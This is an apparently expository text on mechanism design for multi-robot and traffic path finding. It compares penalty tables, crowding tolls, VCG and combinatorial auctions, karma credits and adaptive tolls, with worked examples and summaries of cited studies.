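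In the main example from Bnaya and colleagues, three agents start in different places, and their shortest paths all reach the same crossing, C, at the same step. The three paths cost 8 in total. One agent passes at once and the others wait one and two steps, so the total rises to 8 + 1 + 2 = 11. Bnaya and colleagues then put a penalty of 3 on two of the links that lead to C, at the step when the agents would use them. Those two agents take detours instead, and the third passes without waiting. The total falls to 10, and nobody pays the penalty.

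A penalty of 3 is larger than necessary in this example. The two detours add 2 in total, so each adds 1 if they are equally long, and any penalty above 1 makes the direct path worse than the detour. A single penalty would also bring the total down to 10. If only one agent takes a detour, which adds 1, the other two meet at C and one waits a step, so the total is 8 + 1 + 1. The second penalty prevents this remaining conflict but leaves the total at 10.

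The agents could also avoid the penalty by waiting, an option the example leaves out. An agent that waits one step, at a cost of 1, can use the link just after the penalty ends, which costs as much as the detour. If both agents did this, they would reach C together one step later, one of them would have to wait again, and the total would be back at 11. The designer can prevent this by extending the penalty to the next step.

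Because the agents plan as if alone, the example attributes to tolls an improvement that better planning might achieve without them. An agent that expected two others at C, with an equal chance of each place in the queue, would expect to wait one step on average. Even without a toll, the detour would then look as good as the direct path. The model is probably realistic for simple robots with no information about traffic, but less so for robots that can predict one another.

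The tolls can still work even if the designer wrongly assumes that agents ignore one another. Suppose that no two agents' paths conflict, and that each path would be its agent's best on an empty map, penalties included. The presence of other agents can only make the alternatives worse, so no agent gains by switching and the outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Finding the penalties

To compute a penalty table for a larger problem, Bnaya and colleagues start with an empty one and repeat three steps:

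1. Predict the paths that agents would choose under the current penalties.
2. List the places and time steps at which those paths conflict.
3. Add penalties to discourage the conflicts.

The exhaustive version of this loop considers all of each agent's cheapest paths and finds how much more that agent's next-cheapest path would cost. A penalty smaller than this difference would change nothing, while a larger one would make the agent abandon its current paths, even though one of them might belong to a conflict-free combination. A linear program therefore chooses penalties just large enough to make the agent with the smallest difference indifferent between its current paths and its next-cheapest one.

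The loop ends when the cheapest paths include at least one combination without conflicts, but the agents may not choose that combination. An agent that is indifferent between equally cheap paths can keep its old one and collide. The rovers needed a safety margin for the same reason, but the exhaustive version has none by design.

It is also slow. If each agent has 10 cheapest paths, three agents have 1,000 combinations of paths and 20 agents have 10^20. A limited version therefore considers only a few of each agent's cheapest paths, chosen at random.

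In each round, the sampling version draws one lowest-cost path per agent and keeps a record of all the conflicts from earlier rounds. It then creates 50 candidate tables by giving each conflict a random penalty between 0 and 1, simulates the agents under each table, and keeps the best table. When every step costs 1, a single penalty below 1 is too small to make an agent take a longer path, but it can move the agent to another path of the same length. Open maps have many equally short paths, so small penalties can probably separate the agents without adding much to their path lengths.

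The sampling version can tax either the conflict point itself or a randomly chosen link that leads to it. In another example from the paper, agents 1 and 2 can each reach their goals through C at a cost of 2, and agent 2 also has a direct link with a cost of 3. Without penalties they meet at C and one waits a step, for a total of 5. Suppose that the designer adds a penalty of 1.1 and, for simplicity, that agents cannot avoid it by waiting:

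- If the penalty is on C, agent 2 takes its direct link, but agent 1 has to pay. The total is 2 + 1.1 + 3 = 6.1, which is worse than having no penalty.
- If it is on agent 2's link to C, agent 2 again takes the direct link and nobody pays. The total is 5, with no conflict.
- If it is on agent 1's link to C and agent 1 has no other route, agent 1 pays and still meets agent 2. The loop needs another round.

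Taxing a link that leads to the conflict can also separate identical robots, which a common toll on the two corridors could not do. Both robots face the same penalty table, but a penalty on the western approach to a crossing affects only the robot coming from the west, so the designer does not need to know whose robot it is. This doesn't help when two robots leave the same room by the same door, because they have no separate approaches to tax.

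### Tests of the penalty tables

Bnaya and colleagues count penalties as a loss, so their total cost is travel plus the penalties agents pay. They first tested two to five agents on an empty 3 × 3 grid, with 50 random sets of starts and goals. The exhaustive version and both sampling versions came close to the lowest total possible with full cooperation. The table gives the sum of all penalties in each version's penalty table, including those no agent paid.

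| Version | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 11.6 | 41.6 | 75.8 | 100.2 |
| One path per agent | 9.8 | 20.5 | 45 | 1345.9 |
| Up to ten paths per agent | 2 | 16 | 37 | 107.6 |
| Sampling, taxing the conflict point | 8 | 82 | 145.8 | 90.9 |
| Sampling, taxing a link to it | 0 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 53.6 |

With five agents, the version that considers one path per agent added more than 13 times as much in penalties as the exhaustive version. It was also the only version that sometimes did no better than having no penalties. Five agents occupy more than half of the nine cells, and most have several paths of equal length. Penalties based on one path per agent probably pushed the agents onto paths the search had not checked, where new conflicts led to more penalties.

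Bnaya and colleagues next tested 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth of the cells blocked. The exhaustive version was too slow to run, but 1,000 rounds of the sampling versions took less time than considering ten paths per agent. All the versions they could run reduced the total cost considerably. Taxing a link gave the lowest total, while taxing the conflict point gave shorter travel but higher payments, so the better choice depends on whether the designer can return the money. They deliberately put the starts and goals in narrow places close to those of other agents, so ordinary traffic would probably gain less.

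The last test put 10 agents on a large map from the computer game *Dragon Age: Origins*. Both sampling versions did much better than the limited searches, and the agents paid very little. Most of the improvement came from agents moving to paths that were neither tolled nor crowded.

A penalty table is valid for only one set of trips. The designer must know each agent's starting place, starting time and destination, and must compute a new table if any of these change. A robot that runs one step late may miss the penalty meant for it and then meet a robot the designer expected it to avoid. For robots that cooperate, *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) instead updates link weights from current traffic. It simulates 600 robots in a warehouse with 1,091 free cells.

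### The price of a limit on crowding

Sometimes the designer only wants to limit how many agents are in one place. In *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019), the designer does this with a toll, and the limit determines its amount.

With a continuous stream of carts in the two corridors, the short corridor costs 2 + 5x and the long one costs 3 + 5(1 − x), where x is the share of carts in the short corridor. Without a toll, x settles at 0.6. If the operator wants no more than half the carts in the short corridor, the toll there must be 1, because at x = 0.5 the short corridor costs 4.5 and the long one 5.5. For any cap k below 0.6, the toll is 6 − 10k. The table shows several caps, with total costs that exclude tolls.

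| Cap on the short corridor | Share that uses it | Toll | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.000 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 4.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 5.200 |

The general rule uses the potential, which selfish traffic minimizes. The designer minimizes the potential subject to the cap and sets the toll equal to the cap's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which this minimum would fall if the cap were loosened slightly. In the example, the potential changes at a rate of 10x − 6 as x increases. A toll of t adds t to this rate, so the new minimum is at x = k when t = 6 − 10k. If the cap does not bind, loosening it does not change the minimum, and the toll is zero.

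Li and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with these tolls always respects the limits, as long as congestion costs rise strictly with use. The toll is fixed, so the operator does not have to adjust it to current traffic, as they would with a marginal-cost toll. A cap can also reduce total cost. The cap of 0.55 produces the best possible split of the carts, with the same difference in tolls between the corridors as under marginal-cost tolls. Tighter caps raise the total cost, so the operator would need another reason for them, such as leaving room for staff.

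If the operator enforces a cap without a toll, there may be no equilibrium, as Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) explain in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*. With half the carts in the short corridor, every cart in the long one could save 1 unit of time by switching. Each cart is too small to break the cap alone, so all of them want to switch, but they cannot all do so. A toll of 1 removes the incentive. Su and colleagues note that a queueing delay can also remove it. If carts had to queue for 1 unit of time to enter the short corridor, the traffic would split in the same way, but the time would be lost, whereas the operator could refund a toll.

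Su and colleagues also allow travellers to value destinations differently, as passengers of air taxis with limited landing slots might. They prove that if crowding costs have a standard form, adding a capacity price to the marginal-cost toll on each full link makes the best outcome within the capacity limits an equilibrium.

Li and colleagues applied their method to simulated ride-share drivers in Seattle on a Friday night. Every 15 minutes, each driver either waits for a passenger or moves to a neighbouring district. A driver who moves reaches the chosen district with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in another neighbouring one. The company wants at least 10 drivers in Belltown, where demand varies a great deal. Since this is a minimum and not a cap, the toll becomes a subsidy for being in Belltown. The company pays it only when fewer than 10 drivers would otherwise be there. The subsidy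 also changed the number of drivers in neighbouring Capitol Hill, so the company has to take other districts into account when it sets an incentive in one.

They also used limits to bring selfish drivers closer to the best total outcome. For 3,500 drivers, they compared the equilibrium with the best distribution and set limits where the two differed most. With 200 limits, each on one action in one district at one time, the gap in total reward fell below 5%.

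A follow-up by the same group, *Online constraint satisfaction for Markov decision process congestion games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019), simulates a true cap of 400 drivers per zone in each 12-minute step. It models 10,000 drivers in Manhattan between 9 a.m. and noon, using data from more than 600,000 taxi trips. Without tolls, three of the 63 zones exceeded the cap. Tolls of at most $0.15 per step, which the designer adjusted according to crowding, cut the total excess from over 200 drivers to fewer than 5. The average driver's costs changed by less than 0.1%.

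Such small tolls could plausibly work because drivers in equilibrium do about equally well in every zone they use, so a few cents can make some of them move to another zone. But the result depends on simulated drivers who respond to every cent, and real drivers may not notice a toll of $0.15.

### Limits with whole robots

For a large crowd, a cap on the average number of drivers is nearly a cap on the actual number, but this is not true for a few robots. The warehouse model of Li and colleagues measures congestion by adding up probabilities, so robots could stay within a cap of one per cell and still collide.

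Tolls may also fail to put the right number of robots in a corridor. Suppose the building's owner bears the cost of collisions, so the short corridor costs each robot 2 and the long one 3, and the owner wants only one robot in the short corridor. Both robots enter it if the toll is below 1, and neither does if the toll is above 1. At exactly 1 they are indifferent, so one robot in each corridor is an equilibrium, but so is a collision. If the long corridor cost B 4 instead of 3, any toll between 1 and 2 would send A through the long corridor and B through the short one.

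On larger maps, there may be no suitable price. Harks (2019), in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, proves that prices can hold whole agents to a target number on each link exactly when the duality gap is zero. The gap is how much the lowest possible cost would fall if agents could split themselves between paths, with the target still the limit on each link.

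In one example, three one-way links form a triangle, and each link has room for one robot. Three robots start at different corners, and each needs to travel along two links. Any two robots need the same link, so only one robot can use the triangle. The other two must take private detours, which cost 1 extra each, so the lowest total extra cost is 2. If each robot could send half of itself through the triangle and half along its detour, every link would be exactly full and the total extra cost would be 1.5, leaving a gap of 0.5.

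Suppose the designer charges only for full links, as a capacity price requires. The robot in the triangle fills two links and leaves the third empty and free. Each of the other robots would use the empty link and one of the full ones, so each full link must cost at least 1 to keep those robots out. But then the first robot must pay at least 2 and would rather take its detour.

The designer can get round this by charging slightly more than 1 for the empty link and nothing for the others. Two robots then take their detours, and the third uses the triangle for free. This amounts to setting the limit on the empty link to zero, and there is no gap for that target. But the designer has to decide in advance which robot benefits.

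According to Harks, suitable prices exist if all agents start from the same place, such as a depot, even if their goals differ. The link costs must be the same for every agent and never fall as use rises, and the target must not include wasteful trips. The prices also work if agents account for the crowding they would cause by switching, since this only makes switching less attractive. The prices guarantee that the target is an equilibrium, but there may be others.

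### Comparing the three methods

The table compares the methods as the original papers present them.

| | Link costs (Yu and colleagues) | Penalty table (Bnaya and colleagues) | Price of a limit (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A few, who respond to one another | A few, who ignore one another until they meet | A large crowd, who respond to crowding |
| Who pays | Charges can differ between agents | Same charges for everyone | Same charges for everyone |
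| Timing | None | Exact time step | Exact time step |
| What the designer must know | Starts, goals and what each agent pays on each link | Starts, goals, travel costs and exact timing | Starting distribution, costs and how drivers move |
| Guarantee | One smoothed equilibrium, which may miss the target | None that the loop ends or that agents avoid conflicts | The equilibrium respects the limit |

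The price of a limit has the strongest guarantee, but it controls crowding rather than individual collisions. It is a good choice for a city or a very large fleet. For a few robots at a crossing, the penalty table works better because it can charge for the exact place and moment they would meet. It needs reliable timing, which is easier to get in a warehouse than on a public road. Link costs suit a designer who wants particular agents on particular routes and is free to charge them differently, though a contractor may object to paying more than a rival for the same aisle.

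## Selling right of way: auctions, credits and places in the queue

A toll changes the cost of a path, but each robot still chooses its own path, so two robots can pick paths that meet. The designer can instead sell the contested space. The robots' owners report how much the space is worth to them, and the designer allocates it so that no two robots have the same place at the same time. This solves the coordination problem, but the allocation depends on what the owners report, and they will exaggerate if that gets their robots priority.

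### Two robots and one cell

Robots A and B want to enter the same empty cell at the same step. Entering now is worth 5 to A's owner and 3 to B's, and waiting is worth nothing to either. If the higher bidder went first at no charge, both owners would bid as high as the rules permit. If the winner paid its own bid, A's owner would try to bid just above B's bid, which would be at most 3, and A would lose its turn if its owner guessed too low.

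In a second-price auction, the higher bidder goes first and pays the other's bid, so A's bid decides whether A wins but not how much it pays. The table gives A's gain, the value of its turn minus its payment, when B bids 3. The second column gives the gain if the turn were worth only 2 to A.

| A's bid | Gain if the turn is worth 5 | Gain if the turn is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
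| 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 100 | 2 | −1 |

In each column, no bid does better than the honest one, and this is true whatever B bids. A mechanism with this property is called truthful, or strategyproof.

The same payment would stop the contractors from exaggerating the extra cost of the long corridor, which was truly 1 for each of them. If the winner of the short corridor pays the amount the other reported, a contractor that reports 4 against a rival's 1 pays 1 for something worth 1 and gains nothing. If the rival then reports 5, it wins but pays 4 for something worth 1, and so loses 3.

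### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this payment to any number of agents. The designer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays the loss it causes the others, which is the highest total reported value they could have had without it minus the total they get with it.

Suppose A wants to drive straight across a junction, which would block B and C, but B and C can go at the same time. Going first is worth 5 to A, 3 to B and 4 to C. The designer lets B and C go, for a total of 7. Without B, the designer would let A go, for a total of 5. With B there, the others get only C's 4, so B pays the difference, 1. By the same calculation, C pays 5 − 3 = 2, and A, which waits, pays nothing.

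An agent does best here by reporting its true value, because its gain equals its own value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported values for that allocation, minus an amount that its report cannot affect. The agent therefore gains most when the designer maximizes the sum of its true value and the others' reports, which is what the designer does if the agent reports honestly. A marginal-cost toll also charges an agent for the harm it causes others, but the designer has to know the cost of delay beforehand.

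The guarantee only covers an agent that lies alone. If A's turn were worth 8, then with honest bids A would go and pay 7. B could get through by overbidding alone, but it would pay 4 for a turn worth 3. C could do the same, but it would pay 5 for a turn worth 4. But if B and C both bid 9, both go and neither pays anything, because either bid would beat A's without the other. A company with two robots at the junction could easily arrange this, so the designer should treat robots with the same owner as one bidder.

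### Auctions for whole paths

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding as a Combinatorial Auction* (Amir, Sharon and Stern, 2015) proposed selling complete paths. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of items. Here an item is a place at a particular time step, and a path is a bundle of these items. If the auctioneer sells each item only once, no two robots can be in the same place at the same step.

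The iBundle auction runs in rounds and starts with all prices at zero. Each robot bids for every path with the lowest sum of travel cost and price. The auctioneer provisionally accepts the most valuable set of bids that do not conflict, then raises the prices of the paths that the losing robots bid for. A robot whose three-step paths now have a price of 1 will also bid for its four-step paths at a price of zero, since both total 4. Because a robot could wait at any point along the way, the number of paths grows exponentially as robots consider longer ones. The auction therefore stores each robot's paths in a compact diagram instead of a list.

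Amir and colleagues claim that such auctions can find the best plan and resist manipulation, but the auctions are slow. Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that iBundle scales about as well as conflict-based search, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The negotiation method by Gautier and colleagues is faster but doesn't ensure that honest reporting is each agent's best strategy.

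In the mechanisms of Friedrich and colleagues, a robot reports the value of reaching its goal and its cost per time step instead of bidding for paths, and a planner chooses the paths. For large fleets, the planner has to be approximate, and a robot can then gain by lying under VCG payments.

The junction with A, B and C shows why. A planner might take the robots in order of their bids and let each one go if its way is still clear. If A, B and C honestly bid 5, 3 and 4, A goes alone and the total is 5, although B and C together would have given 7. If C bids 6 instead, it goes first and B can go at the same time. The payment formula then charges C 5 − 3 = 2 for a turn worth 4, so C gains 2 by lying, because the false bid leads the planner to the better choice of robots.

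The remedy is to set a list of plans before reading any bids, then choose the plan on the list with the highest reported total. Such planners are called "maximal in range". The list may leave out the best plan, but no robot can change the list by lying, so the argument for honesty still holds for the plans on it.

Friedrich and colleagues built three mechanisms, all of them truthful:

- Payment-CBS finds the best plan with conflict-based search. It then repeats the search once for each robot, leaving that robot out, to compute the payments.
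- Exhaustive-PBS starts from each robot's shortest path. Whenever two robots conflict, it considers both ways of giving one priority over the other, and its list contains every conflict-free plan it reaches.
- Monte-Carlo prioritized planning draws random priority orders, usually 100. For each order, it plans the robots one at a time, with each robot avoiding those ahead of it.

The first two methods could not handle large fleets within time limits of 60 to 90 minutes. The third method's computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots and the number of orders. Friedrich and colleagues used it for 1,810 robots on a 32 × 32 map, more robots than the map has cells. This was possible because robots could wait off the map before starting and disappeared at their goals. On three-dimensional maps, made by stacking flat maps five high, the method found a plan for thousands of drones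 in every run.

The baseline was a first-come-first-served rule, which plans the robots in a single random order and charges nothing. European drone airspace regulations use a similar rule. On crowded maps, the random-order auction gave robots more total value than the baseline, and the size of the gain depended heavily on how much the robots' costs and values varied. On a three-dimensional map of Paris, where drones had plenty of room, even the best possible plan was barely better than first come, first served.

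In the 1,810-robot test, almost all payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the robots cause one another little harm, but the payment rule makes that doubtful. To avoid replanning without each robot, the random-order auction calculates a robot's payment by leaving its path in every plan and ignoring only its value and cost. A robot that blocks others in all 100 plans therefore pays nothing for blocking them. With only one plan, no robot would pay, however bad the congestion. The rule is still truthful, but its payments can be much smaller than the delay a robot causes.

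### Bidding at each conflict

Robots can also bid only when they meet. In *SPARCAS* (Das, Nath and Saha, 2019), each robot follows its shortest path, and robots hold an auction whenever they compete for space at a junction. They need no information about distant traffic, and a new robot can join at any time without the others having to replan.

A separate second-price auction for each cell would prevent collisions but could cause deadlock. Suppose a junction is a small roundabout with four cells. Two robots are inside, and two others win the auctions for the empty cells. If each robot then needs a cell that another occupies, none can move.

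Das and colleagues therefore never allow more than m − 1 robots in a roundabout with m cells, so one with four cells holds at most three. Among the sets of moves that respect this limit, the mechanism picks the one with the highest total bid and charges VCG payments. Das, Nath and Saha (2021) claim only that the junctions in a later version, *OMCoRP*, are "locally deadlock-free". Robots can still get stuck in a jam that stretches across several junctions.

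The later version also changes who runs the auction. In the earlier one, the robots exchange bids and each computes the result, so a robot that waits to see a rival's bid of 5 could bid 4.9, lose, and make the rival pay nearly the full value of its turn. In the later one, robots send their bids to a trusted device at the junction, which keeps them secret.

The money is split equally among robots that are elsewhere at the time, so the operator makes no profit. This is harmless if every robot has a different owner. But suppose A's owner has half of the robots that share the money, a turn is worth 2 to A, and B bids 3. If A bids its true value of 2, B wins and pays 2, and A's owner receives 1. If A bids 2.9 instead, B still wins but pays 2.9, and A's owner receives 1.45.

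Das and colleagues simulated up to 500 robots. On a 100 × 100 map, a planner that searches for the best joint plan solved 35% of cases with 50 robots within 20 minutes and none with 100. The auctions solved all of these cases, and their paths were close to the shortest possible where a comparison was available. In a smaller simulation of up to 10 wheeled robots, the longest auction took about 0.06 seconds, while one movement took 6.5 seconds.

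The robots belonged to economy, regular and premium classes, with weights of 0.02, 0.065 and 0.2. A robot's value for moving was its weight multiplied by one plus the time it had waited, so an economy robot that had waited nine steps was as urgent as a premium robot that had just arrived. With many robots on the map, Das and colleagues found that premium robots waited less and paid more. In the 2019 tests, however, about 95% of robots paid nothing, and with 75 robots the average payment was about 0.5% of the average value. The researchers set the robots' values by formula, so the tests measured speed and delay but not whether owners would bid honestly.

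Chandra, Maligi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Efficient Multi-Agent Path Finding with Strategic Agents for Social Navigation*, use bids to decide the whole order at a doorway or narrow hallway. The highest bidder goes first, the next highest second, and so on. A robot's benefit is its value multiplied by a reward that falls with its arrival time. Suppose three robots bid 6, 4 and 3, and the rewards for the three turns are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Without the first robot, the others would each move up one turn, so it pays

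4(1 − 1/2) + 3(1/2 − 1/3) = 2.5.

The second robot pays 0.5 for holding up the third, which pays nothing.

In simulations of a doorway, a hallway and an intersection with 4 to 50 agents, this method, SocialMAPF, had no collisions, while conflict-based search had up to 50. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the payments. Chandra and colleagues gave the conflict-based planner randomly altered costs to represent information it lacked, and agents could then move several cells at a time, so it planned for movements that differed from the real ones. The auction avoided collisions by letting only one agent through at a time, which a free lottery for the order would also have done.

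Friedrich and colleagues point out that in SocialMAPF's auctions, bidding truthfully is best only for an agent that ignores what comes next. The other junction auctions share this limitation. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 to A if it gets through two junctions on time, and nothing otherwise. If a rival will bid 10 at the second junction, A wastes its money by paying 3 at the first. A's best bid at the first junction therefore depends on what it expects later. Das and colleagues reply that two robots that have competed at a junction do not compete there again, but they may still meet at the next one.

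### Fair paths and shared evasive manoeuvres

An auction that maximizes total value may leave the same robot waiting every time. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* therefore restricts the choice to fair plans. It measures each agent's welfare, the value of arriving minus the cost of the trip, and uses three tests of fairness:

- All agents' welfare must lie within a set distance of each other.
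- The worst-off agent must do as well as possible.
- No other plan may offer percentage gains to some agents that add up to more than the percentage losses to others.

Agents report their cost per step, and the mechanism selects the plan with the highest total welfare among those that pass. Each agent pays the lowest cost per step it could have reported and still secured its path, multiplied by the number of steps.

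The paper states without proof that this is truthful, which seems doubtful for two reasons. First, the list of fair plans depends on the costs that agents report, so a robot could lie to change the list. Second, the payment rule can reward lying. Suppose a robot whose true cost is 0.6 per step gets a path of 4 steps if it reports more than 0.5 per step, and a path of 6 steps otherwise. If it is honest, it spends 2.4 on travel and pays 0.5 × 4 = 2, for a total of 4.4. If it reports 0.4, it spends 3.6 on travel and pays nothing, because any lower report would have given it the same path. Charging only for the two steps it saves, 0.5 × 2 = 1, would reduce the honest total to 3.4, below the 3.6 it would spend by lying. The experiments measured how fast the planners found fair plans and did not test the payments.

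*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) uses an auction to divide the effort of swerving among robots. A controller constantly checks whether the robots' intended movements would bring them too close together. If so, it computes the total correction needed, and the robots bid for "avoidance credit", which excuses them from part of it. The credits add up to 1, so when two robots meet, one with a credit of 0.7 makes 30% of the correction and the other makes 70%. Each robot bids a price and a maximum amount of credit, and pays according to the VCG rule. The robots can revise their bids until none makes further changes. Together they always make the full correction, so they stay apart however the credit is divided.

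In a test with four real robots, one robot met three oncoming robots one after another. The researchers made each robot's value for credit rise eightfold with every encounter. The first robot won credits of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.92. Its corrective turning totaled 3.40 radians, 35% less than the 5.20 it needed under a controller that ignores preferences. The total for all four robots hardly changed. The last robot it met had to turn 3.46 radians instead of 2.18, the most of the four. The test covered only one scenario, and the researchers chose the preferences. The robots also bid at the start of an encounter, before anyone knows how much swerving it will require, so an owner cannot tell exactly what it is buying.

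### Credits for giving way

Payments favour owners with more money, and some operators may not want to handle money at all. Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues (2026), in *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding*, use credits that agents cannot trade. When two robots' plans conflict, each computes how many extra steps it would need to avoid the other. Its score is

extra steps + τ × karma balance,

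where τ sets how much the past counts. The robot with the lower score replans. Its balance rises by the number of extra steps it takes, and the other's balance falls by the same amount. A robot that has often given way therefore has a higher score and is less likely to have to do so again.

Suppose A always needs 2 extra steps to avoid B, B needs 3 to avoid A, and τ is 0.5, the value used in the main tests.

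| Conflict | A's score | B's score | Who replans | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | A | A 2, B −2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | B | A −1, B 1 |
| Third | 1.5 | 3.5 | A | A 1, B −1 |

Without karma, A would replan every time and take 6 extra steps in total. With karma, the total is 7, but B takes 3 of them.

Riehl and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated warehouse on grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 cells, where robots picked up and delivered packages for 100 time steps. Average delivery times were similar to those under a rule that always makes the robot with the smaller detour take it, but varied less from task to task. When τ was large, the robots shared the detours more equally but deliveries took longer. The simulation reset every balance to zero at each new pickup, so the credits evened out delays between deliveries, but a robot could not save them up over a working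 day.

The method assumes cooperative robots that report their extra steps honestly. If A claims to need 10 extra steps instead of 2, B has to give way three times in a row before A has to. A can avoid giving way at all if it picks up a new package first, because its balance then returns to zero. When A does give way, it earns credit for the 10 steps it claimed. A robot can therefore gain by lying under karma, unlike under VCG payments. This makes karma better suited to one company's fleet than to rival contractors, unless the operator can check the detours itself.

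### Places in the queue

At an autonomous intersection, cars send requests to a roadside unit, which tells each car when to cross, usually in the order the requests arrived. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025) propose changing the times on these requests according to the driver's route. If the planner wants fewer cars on a route, the roadside unit treats requests from cars on that route as if they had arrived later. Those cars then wait longer, which makes the route less attractive, much as a toll would.

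The model treats traffic as a continuous stream and adds a fixed delay to each route. As in Rosenthal's game, the equilibrium minimizes a potential. All equilibria have the same total cost, so the planner need not worry about which one the traffic reaches. In a network like the one in Braess's paradox, delaying only the shortcut route moved all traffic to the best routes, so nobody had to wait.

Kosay and colleagues also tested the method on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections and 76 links. Delays of up to two minutes at an intersection closed 71.1% of the gap between selfish traffic and the best possible traffic, and delays of up to 30 seconds closed 51.3%. Because the gap was small to begin with, the longer delays cut total travel time by only about 2.5%, from 8.04 million minutes to 7.84 million, and the shorter ones cut it to 7.89 million.

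A more detailed simulation of one intersection supports the assumption that changing a request's time adds a roughly constant delay. But the simulation covered only changes of 10 seconds, and no car's request could move past the next car's. If cars arrive two seconds apart, this limits each change to less than two seconds. The incentive would then be weakest in heavy traffic, when the planner needs it most. Longer delays would require cars to overtake one another or use separate lanes.

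The roadside unit, like any traffic light, keeps cars apart at the intersection whether or not it changes their requests. It also needs information about each car's route. Cars that have followed the same roads so far look identical until their routes divide, unless they report their plans honestly.

### Auctions compared with tolls

In the two-corridor game, an auction can allocate the short corridor to one robot. That corridor is worth 1 more than the long one, so both owners bid 1 for it. The designer breaks the tie at random and charges the winner 1. The robots never collide, and each has a cost of 3, including any payment. Under the best equal toll, they collide half the time and each has an expected cost of 5.5, including the toll.

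In this example, the safety comes entirely from telling each robot where to go. A public coin toss would be just as safe, and nobody would have to pay. An auction improves on a coin toss only when some robots are in more of a hurry than others and there is too little space for everyone. This is consistent with the result on the Paris map, where first come, first served was almost as good as the best plan. For much ordinary traffic, a simple right-of-way rule is probably enough.

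Robots must also keep to their allocated routes once they start moving. As with the rovers' lottery, a robot sent the long way round has no reason to disobey if it would bear the cost of a collision. If the building's owner bears that cost instead, switching routes lowers the robot's own cost from 3 to 2, so the designer needs a gate or a fine of more than 1. Das and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a collision is infinitely costly to every robot. A shopper in the superstore or a robot with a broken radio cannot bid, so the robots still need sensors and brakes to avoid hitting anyone or anything outside the auction.

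Every robot in an auction must be able to communicate with the auctioneer before each conflict, or before the trip if the auction sells whole paths. Someone must also compute the allocation in time, collect the payments and keep the bids secret. Posted tolls require much less communication and administration, since the designer can publish them in advance and robots can plan without talking to anyone. But the designer must set the tolls before hearing from the owners, and so needs another way to learn how much each robot's delay costs its owner.

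## Setting tolls when the agents' costs are unknown

If robots make the same trips again and again, a designer can set a toll, watch how they respond and adjust it. The designer needs no bids and little knowledge of the robots' costs, but the robots will spend some time under the wrong tolls.

### Correcting a toll by trial and error

Take the continuous stream of carts again, with costs of 2 + 5x in the short corridor and 3 + 5(1 − x) in the long one. A toll of 1 keeps the share x in the short corridor down to half, but now the operator doesn't know the costs and can only count carts. After each round, the operator sets

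new toll = old toll + γ × (x − 0.5),

or zero if this is negative. The factor γ determines the size of the corrections. At a toll of t, the carts settle at x = (6 − t)/10, which gives the results in the table.

| Round | γ = 5: toll, share | γ = 10: toll, share | γ = 20: toll, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.55 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.525 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
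| 4 | 0.875, 0.5125 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0.4 |

One unit of toll moves a tenth of the carts, so each round multiplies the error in the toll by 1 − γ/10. The toll converges for any γ below 20, and at 20 it swings back and forth forever.

To choose γ, the operator therefore needs to know roughly how strongly the carts respond. Li and colleagues used the same kind of rule in their Manhattan simulation, where the designer had no model of the drivers' costs. They prove that the rule converges if γ is small enough compared with the slope of the flattest congestion cost. In the corridors, their limit would be 2.5, which is cautious. They also allow for drivers who only come close to an equilibrium. After k rounds, their bound on the remaining error has one part that shrinks as 1/k and another proportional to the average error in the drivers' responses, which never shrinks if the drivers keep making the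 same mistakes.

Late information makes swings more likely. If each count reaches the operator one round late, γ = 10, which was perfect before, makes the toll repeat the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. In simulations in *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (2019), delayed information also disturbed tolls that vary with congestion more than constant ones.

The designer can also set tolls by watching for queues. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes a rule that gradually raises the toll on any link with a queue until the queue disappears. As in the corridors, the toll replaces the wait without changing the routes. According to the survey, the rule assumes that the exchange rate between money and time is known and that traffic can run exactly at capacity without a queue.

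### Regret

Regret measures the effect of the mistakes as the total cost over all rounds so far, minus what that total would have been if the designer had known the agents' costs from the start. A method is "no-regret" if the average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022), Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues apply the correction rule to a whole road network. Travellers differ in where they are going and how much they value time, and both vary randomly from day to day. The designer sees only how many vehicles use each road. Jalota and colleagues track regret and traffic above capacity separately, because a designer could keep regret low by charging nothing and letting the roads overload. In the corridor example, the total cost is 5 both with no toll and with half the carts in each corridor, so regret would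 not reflect that the short corridor is over its limit when there is no toll.

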